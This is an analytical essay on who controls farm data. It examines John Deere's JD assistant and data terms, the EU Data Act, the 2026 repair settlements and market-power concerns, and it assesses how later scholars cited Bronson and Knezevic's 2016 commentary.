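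Selected American farmers got access to JD in September. *約翰迪爾推 AI 助理 JD 整合農場數據助農民精準耕作* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, reported that Deere planned a wide release in mid-November, with both JD and Operations Center free. The early evidence that JD helps comes mostly from Deere. In a company video described in AgNavigator's *'A whole other level of analysis,' John Deere reveals AI chatbot* (2026), the Minnesota farmer Shawn Feikema said that JD let him make decisions faster, using information that had not been worth the trouble of looking up before. His account is believable, and it is a real answer to the complaint that farmers hand over data and get little back.

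The answers come from the farmer's own records, which Deere presents as an advantage over general advice. This is probably true for questions about fuel use or a slow sprayer, but it is a weakness when choosing seed, because one farm has too few fields to compare hybrids reliably, as the pooling example showed.

Deere also said at the launch that it would not use a farm's data to train JD or any other AI system. This promise would be valuable because training could let a company turn farmers' records into a product it controls. But the promise is missing from the ten principles, and the data statement lets Deere use customers' data to develop new products. Farmers would have firmer protection if Deere wrote the promise into its contracts.

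JD may also increase how much data Deere collects. When its data are incomplete, JD asks the farmer for the missing data. This is better than guessing, but it gives farmers a new reason to put all their data in one place.

### The European Union's Data Act

EU law gives farmers some rights over tractor data that do not depend on Deere's goodwill. The Data Act, a regulation adopted in 2023, has applied to connected products, including tractors, since 12 September 2025. Anyone who owns, rents or leases a machine can demand the data it generates, free of charge and at the same quality as the manufacturer's. That person can also tell the manufacturer to send the data to another company, including a competitor. The other company may use the data to offer a service, such as repairs or agronomic advice, but not to develop a competing tractor.

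Deere tells European customers that each machine generally takes between 50 and 200 measurements, at intervals ranging from one second to half an hour. That could produce between 1,000 and 7.2 million readings over a ten-hour day. Deere already supplies many of these through its standard software connections, which it says it designed around what customers asked for most. Customers can fill in a form to request the rest of the data that the law covers. The form is some of the best support for Bronson and Knezevic's claim about access, because it confirms that Deere holds machine data that its ordinary tools do not supply.

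A further duty applies to connected products placed on the EU market after 12 September 2026. Manufacturers must design them so that users can get the data directly by default, where this is relevant and technically feasible. Deere does not have to rebuild older machines, whose owners still have to ask for the data. Since farmers keep tractors for many years, direct access will spread slowly.

The Act also requires Deere to have a contract with the user before it uses non-personal data, and forbids it from using them to gain insights into the user's economic situation, assets or production methods that could undermine the user's commercial position. Constantin (2026), in *John Deere launches JD, an AI assistant that answers questions*, describes this as a ban on working out what a farm is worth and points out that Deere's ten principles contain no similar ban. The ban addresses the fear that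 companies will use farm data to set prices, but it will be hard to enforce because a farmer who receives a high quote cannot see how the company arrived at it.

Constantin thinks EU law already requires most of Deere's ten principles. This is fair for the promises about control and sharing, but the Act has no equivalent of "clear value".

Even in Europe, farmers do not get ownership of the data. Berisha and colleagues point out that the Act grants rights to access and use data but does not define who owns it. The Act also excludes information that a company derives from the raw data through substantial further work, such as the output of a proprietary algorithm. The rights belong to the machine's user, who is normally the contractor when a farmer hires one to bring a combine. The farmer may then have to ask the contractor for the yield map of their own crop.

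### The repair settlements

Two American legal cases in 2026 gave farmers more control over Deere's machines, but mainly over repairs. Farmers had complained for years that Deere reserved its diagnostic software for authorised dealers, so an owner whose machine showed a fault code had to wait for a dealer and pay the dealer's price.

In April Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle a class action by farmers, without admitting wrongdoing. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a report that the money is for those who paid authorised dealers to repair large equipment from January 2018, and that they would recover 26 to 53 per cent of what they were overcharged. If those percentages refer to the whole fund, the estimated overcharges total between $187 million and $381 million. Deere also agreed to provide digital repair tools for ten years.

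In July Deere settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, and with Illinois, Arizona, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin. As Insurance Journal reported in *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026), Deere must give farmers and independent mechanics the repair resources its dealers have, also for ten years. It must share a new resource once more than half its dealers have it, so dealers can still get it first.

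Both settlements need a court's approval, and there is no sign that either has received it. Farm Action's guide for farmers, *John Deere Settlement* (2026), still called the repair settlement "proposed" on 9 September. The National Agricultural Law Center says the July agreement takes effect only after final approval, and the FTC lists its case as pending.

Neither settlement determines who may keep a farm's yield records or build models from them. But repair and data overlap in Operations Center PRO Service, Deere's repair software for owners. The FTC's order covers this software, according to Western Ag Network's *Farmers Gain New Repair Rights in Deere Settlement* (2026). Owners reach it through Operations Center, where they add each machine by its serial number, as John Deere (2025) explained when announcing the tool. A farmer who wants to repair a tractor without a dealer therefore has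 a reason to join Deere's data platform.

### Market power

Farm Action, a non-profit that campaigns against corporate concentration in farming, worries about one company selling both the machine and the tools for understanding its data. Cross (2026), in *John Deere dominates farm machinery. Now it's moving deeper into farm data*, cites the group's estimate that Deere has nearly 35 per cent of American farm machinery sales, and a larger share for large tractors and combines. In a July 2026 report, Farm Action argued that the big manufacturers were buying up software, automation and data firms and extending their control "from field data to machine operation".

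Deere says that farmers stay in control. They can connect outside advisers and software companies, disconnect them, and bring in data from other brands of machine. This openness makes it easier to run a mixed fleet, and it is a reasonable reply to the claim that Operations Center traps data inside Deere equipment. It also lets Deere receive data about its competitors' machines, and a farmer who buys a rival's tractor may keep using Deere's platform.

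Farm Action's concern is plausible because a platform becomes more useful as records build up in it. A farmer who leaves can take the files, but has to learn another system and give up John Deere's. That would be a mild form of lock-in, even if Deere blocked no downloads. Still, a large share of tractor sales is evidence of power over tractors, not necessarily over data. Neither Cross nor the passages she quotes from Farm Action's report show how many farmers have stayed with Deere because of their data.

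### What farmers control in 2026

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Title to the raw records | No law grants it. Deere describes the data as belonging to farmers, but not in its ten principles. | The Data Act does not grant it. |
| Access | Deere's terms provide it for most data, but only some machine data. | The machine's user has a legal right to it, including data that Deere's standard connections omit. |
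| Moving data to a rival | Deere's terms let farmers export files and connect outside companies. | The user can require Deere to send the data to another company. |
| The pooled data and models | Deere controls them. | Deere controls them, but needs a contract to use the data and must not use them to undermine the user commercially. |

The difference would matter most to a farmer who wanted to leave Deere. A grower in Iowa could export ten years of yield maps because Deere's terms allow it, but Deere can change those terms with notice. A grower in France who owned the combine could demand the data the Act covers and have Deere send them directly to a competitor. Neither grower could take what Deere had learned by comparing their fields with other growers' fields.

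## How later scholars have cited and used the article

Bronson and Knezevic wrote in 2016 that critical scholars had given no attention to farm data. They overlooked Carbonell, who published in the same months, and some much older work. Marquis singles out a 1996 paper in which Wolf and Buttel argued, much as Bronson and Knezevic did twenty years later, that the new tools would continue the "industrial intensification of agriculture".

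The claim is fairer as a remark about critical data studies, the field Bronson and Knezevic were addressing. Theirs was the only one of the special theme's twelve contributions about farming. Bronson told Lougheed (2022), in *From farm gate to server farm, harvesting a rich crop of data*, that critical data scholarship was still "largely silent on agriculture". The field was no longer small, since Kitchin writes of thousands of papers and dozens of books. Scholars of farming had paid more attention to the subject, and Montenegro de Wit and Canfield (2023), in *‘Feeding the world, byte by byte’*, call the collection of data on farms "now well studied".

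### What the citing sentences claim

Iliadis and Russo, the editors of the special theme, used the commentary in their introduction to point out a gap in existing research. They argue that data platforms in food and agriculture are less visible than social media, so critical data studies must look beyond Facebook and Twitter. This argument needs only one good example of a neglected area, so a five-page commentary can easily support it.

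But Iliadis and Russo slightly overstated the article's claim in their editors' summary, published in the same journal that year. Bronson and Knezevic had written that the new tools "may" have implications for relationships of power. Iliadis and Russo wrote that the pair "note" that the tools have such implications, which presents a possibility as a finding.

Fraser (2018), in *Land grab/data grab*, cites the commentary for a simpler point, that companies such as Monsanto and John Deere had created products that depend on devices, sensors and flows of data. Fraser, a geographer, draws on other sources for the argument about power. In that argument, firms use licence agreements to take control of many users' data, which can be worth more combined than as separate records, and the people who supplied the data never receive a share. Fraser calls this a "data grab" and predicts that it will amplify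 the "land grab", meaning the large-scale acquisition of farmland in poorer countries. The best evidence for that link is a study of a 40,000-hectare biofuel plantation in Sierra Leone, where the investor's satellite images and digital maps helped to exclude local people from decisions about land. But that investor was surveying land, so the study doesn't show that data from tractors lead to land deals.

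Montenegro de Wit and Canfield use the commentary as a guide to research questions. They list it with three other works that they say explore farmers' autonomy, data security and "data sovereignty" in richer countries. That description is generous, because Bronson and Knezevic mostly posed questions, though relevant ones. Fraser
 later introduced the term "data sovereignty" to this debate, modelling it on food sovereignty, the right of communities to control their own food systems.

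Marquis cites the commentary once as an example of research on the social and ethical limits of digital farming, and twice alongside a forecast by Wolfert and colleagues that farm data would end up either in closed systems that benefit a few companies or in open ones that give farmers more say. She also cites it for a stronger claim, that digital tools, as they now stand, contribute to corporate concentration and to productivist strategies that worsen environmental damage. Her main source for that claim is Bronson's 2022 book, and she adds the commentary as a "see also".

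That last citation uses the commentary as evidence, but Bronson and Knezevic only raised a question in 2016 and measured neither concentration nor environmental damage. The extra citation also makes the support look broader than it is, because Bronson co-wrote the commentary, wrote the book and supervised Marquis's thesis. For claims about corporate power, the 2024 study of company contracts by Hackfort, Marquis and Bronson is a better source, since it is at least based on documents.

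### Productivism in Canadian policy

Bronson and Knezevic based their charge of productivism largely on one promotional film. Marquis tested a similar idea on a much larger set of texts, examining how Canadian newspapers and the federal government linked digital farming to the environment. She analysed 254 texts from 2016 to 2022: 178 newspaper articles, 38 media releases from the agriculture department and 38 government reports. She read in three rounds, first labelling themes as they came up, then concentrating on passages that presented digital tools as a solution to environmental problems, and finally asking what the tools were supposed to optimise.

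Marquis found what she calls an "ideology of optimization", which combines three beliefs: that digital tools can find the best way to farm sustainably, that optimising a farm's yields or profits will also make it greener, and that all this depends on measuring the farm in ever more detail. In 2022, for example, the agriculture minister, Marie-Claude Bibeau, announced funding to help farmers "optimize the stewardship of the land" while raising their productivity and profits. A 2016 government report recommended frequent soil tests to "optimize crop growth". The report also mentioned reduced losses to the environment, but Marquis reads these as secondary to the crop.

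Montenegro de Wit and Canfield found related language in the publications of international bodies such as the World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. They use the term "data productivism" for the belief that producing and accumulating data is good in itself, much as earlier productivists believed that producing food was. One of their examples is Thule Leneiye, an official at Kenya's agriculture ministry, who spoke at an online event in 2021 about giving small farmers cheaper phones and apps. Leneiye said the aim was to make the sector "more commercially focused, rather than farmers remaining in subsistence". Although Kenya's government does not sell tractors, this is close to the picture of farming in Deere's film.

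Marquis's results are less surprising because she searched for digital farming together with terms such as "sustainability" and "climate", which was bound to turn up many writers who connected them. The Winnipeg Free Press supplied more articles than any other paper, and the same few reporters wrote most of them. One farmer dissented in 2017, doubting that numbers would work better than the human judgement that had kept the family farm profitable since the late 1800s.

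A harder problem is deciding what counts as productivism. A film about bigger harvests clearly counts, but a plan to use fertiliser more sparingly may not. If both do, the term could cover every kind of modern commercial farming. Marquis partly avoids this by treating optimisation as newer and more mathematical than the old drive for output. A more informative test would be which goal is sacrificed when output and the environment conflict.

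Her case study of fertiliser comes close to such a test. In 2020 the Canadian government set a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions from fertiliser to 30 per cent below that year's level by 2030. Farmers feared that new rules would reduce their yields. The government kept the target voluntary and encouraged farmers to apply the right fertiliser at the right rate, time and place, with the help of digital tools. Marquis argues that the language of optimisation protected the existing system from stronger measures. The order of priorities does look productivist, but the texts she studied can't show that the language had this effect. The government may simply have feared protests, an explanation that Marquis herself raises.

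### Bronson's fieldwork

Bronson took up the 2016 article's questions again in her 2022 book, *The Immaculate Conception of Data*. In a podcast interview, ETC Group's *The “Immaculate Conception of Data”* (2023), she described spending time with data scientists at companies such as Deere, Bayer and the Canadian firm Farmers Edge, with government scientists in Canada and the United States, and with activists who call themselves farm "hacktivists". Sullivan (2023), in a review of the book titled *The immaculate conception of data*, writes that the activists came from groups such as Farm Hack and farmOS, which makes open-source software for managing farms, and that most of the Canadian farmers Bronson interviewed ran large, heavily equipped operations.

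Bronson had expected to compare two opposing models, one corporate and one run by activists. The two sides did differ in whose data they collected and for whose benefit, but both described data as raw facts that nobody had made and that could improve farming by themselves. This is the "immaculate conception" of the title. Yet the same people showed her how much work it took to clean and interpret the data. She concluded that their talk was tactical, because people gain authority by speaking for a technology that seems free of politics. The contrast shows that they knew data took work to produce, but not that they chose their words to gain power, and Bronson herself had at first taken the phrases for habit.

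The shared language complicates the 2016 commentary, which presented a public reporting tool as an alternative to the corporate ones. It is also relevant to Carbonell's proposal to open farm datasets to the public. In an article for The Conversation, Bronson criticises campaigners for open farm data who equate access with social and environmental justice. Fraser points out that a farmer with open data still needs the skills, computing power and time to analyse it, and that the largest firms have far more of all three.

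Bronson's findings about designers fit the 2016 predictions better. In the same article, she writes that company scientists build the main commercial systems on data from a few major crops grown on large farms. If so, a grower of mixed vegetables will get little useful advice, whatever the contract says about ownership. Fraser reports that in 2010, 12 per cent of US corn farms under 600 acres used equipment that varies seed or chemicals across a field, compared with 40 per cent of those over 3,000 acres. That gap fits a bias in design, but it could also arise because the equipment is too expensive for small farms.

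Marquis interviewed 18 Canadian investors, entrepreneurs and technologists in farm technology. She found that they tended to put financial success ahead of the environment, and one told her, "I don't really think I understand sustainability." They also tended to regard digital farming as sustainable by definition.

Marquis cites Bronson and Phoebe Sengers's *Big Tech Meets Big Ag* (2022) for the observation that large agri-food corporations are remodelling themselves on firms like Google. Sullivan quotes a representative of a precision farming company who told Bronson, "Our biggest competitor is no longer Monsanto, it's Google." But Bronson points out that people use Facebook without paying, whereas farmers pay for the machine that collects the data and again for the advice. This makes the arrangement look worse for farmers, although as paying customers they can cancel their subscriptions.

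### Questions that became assertions

In the ETC Group interview, Bronson said that firms had passed data to one another and that someone in the industry had told her they sold datasets, but she warned that it was "really hard to find evidence for this". Marquis is firmer in the introduction to her thesis, where she says the 2024 contract study found that companies use farm data to set prices and sell the data to third parties. The study itself reported no explicit evidence that companies set prices this way or sold data for that purpose.

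Bronson was less careful about scale when she wrote in The Conversation that Bayer, after buying Monsanto, could access data from "almost half of all farmers in North America". Her later study counted just over 100,000 FieldView clients in 2018, and the United States alone has about two million farms. She may have been counting everyone who bought Bayer's seed or chemicals, though sales records are very different data from yield maps.

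Later writers also turned the article's question about data ownership into a claim. In 2016 Bronson and Knezevic asked who owned the data that farmers sent to Monsanto. By 2023 Sullivan was writing that Deere, "not the farmer", owned the data from its tractors, and ETC Group made the same claim when introducing its interview with Bronson. Deere's contracts give it wide control of the data but don't clearly make it the owner. In the interview, Bronson said that farmers had no good way to get at their data, which is fair for some of the machine data but too sweeping for harvest records.

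### Are the firms so powerful?

The most interesting objections come from scholars who share many of Bronson's concerns. Legun, Blancaneaux and colleagues (2023), in *A Discussion of The Immaculate Conception of Data by Kelly Bronson*, is an edited conversation among sixteen members of an international book club on the sociology of food and farming. They admired the book, but some of their comments undermine the picture of powerful firms and dependent farmers. (They edited and merged the comments without attributing them, so it is impossible to tell how many people held each view.)

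One participant said that many data companies have too few farmers taking part to produce anything meaningful, and are "hoarding empty, meaningless data". Another said that data differ from seed or pesticide because they can tell a farmer what to do but cannot treat a crop. A third wondered how the companies would make money if their advice did not raise farmers' profits and the hope of selling the data was fading. The money might be coming mainly from investors who believed a story about the future. In that case, the companies would have less power over farmers than their advertising and their critics suggest.

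This seems a good description of a struggling start-up but a poor one of Bayer, whose platform was already widely used. Legun and colleagues print no reply from Bronson, but she had partly answered the point earlier, when she told Lougheed that the big companies collect most of the data because they already have relationships with most farmers in North America and Europe. On that view, a firm can gain power over farmers without data because it already has them as customers, and the data then help it keep them.

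Fraser also notes that some precision farming products are cheap to make, so small firms can compete with large ones. A Belfast company, Sixty-5 Technologies, developed a satellite guidance receiver for tractor roofs, and a determined farmer can buy a drone with a camera and run it without writing any code. These opportunities are mostly in equipment, however. Fraser expects the largest firms to keep their advantage in analysing pooled data, and there is some reason to agree, since estimates improve with data from more fields.

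Other objections concern whom Bronson left out. One participant in the book club thought that few people in alternative food movements were as enthusiastic about data as the activists she studied. Sullivan adds that these activists were often highly trained experts, and that readers might wrongly conclude that only people who believe in data can change the food system. Farm workers and Indigenous people might see things differently. Strömberg (2023), in *“Flawless” data*, asks for more Indigenous voices, for smallholders from poorer countries, and for some account of the fuel, minerals and cheap labour that go into the machines.

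These omissions matter for the question of ownership. The companies and activists in Bronson's account argued over whether farm data should be proprietary or open. A member of the book club who had worked on Māori views of data in New Zealand described a third position, that data from a person's land or plants come with a duty of guardianship. Someone with that view could object to both Deere's pooled database and an open public one, because both let strangers use the data without taking on the duty. Another participant asked whether a Māori community could reshape digital tools to fit this idea, or whether breaking knowledge into small pieces for pooling had already made that impossible.
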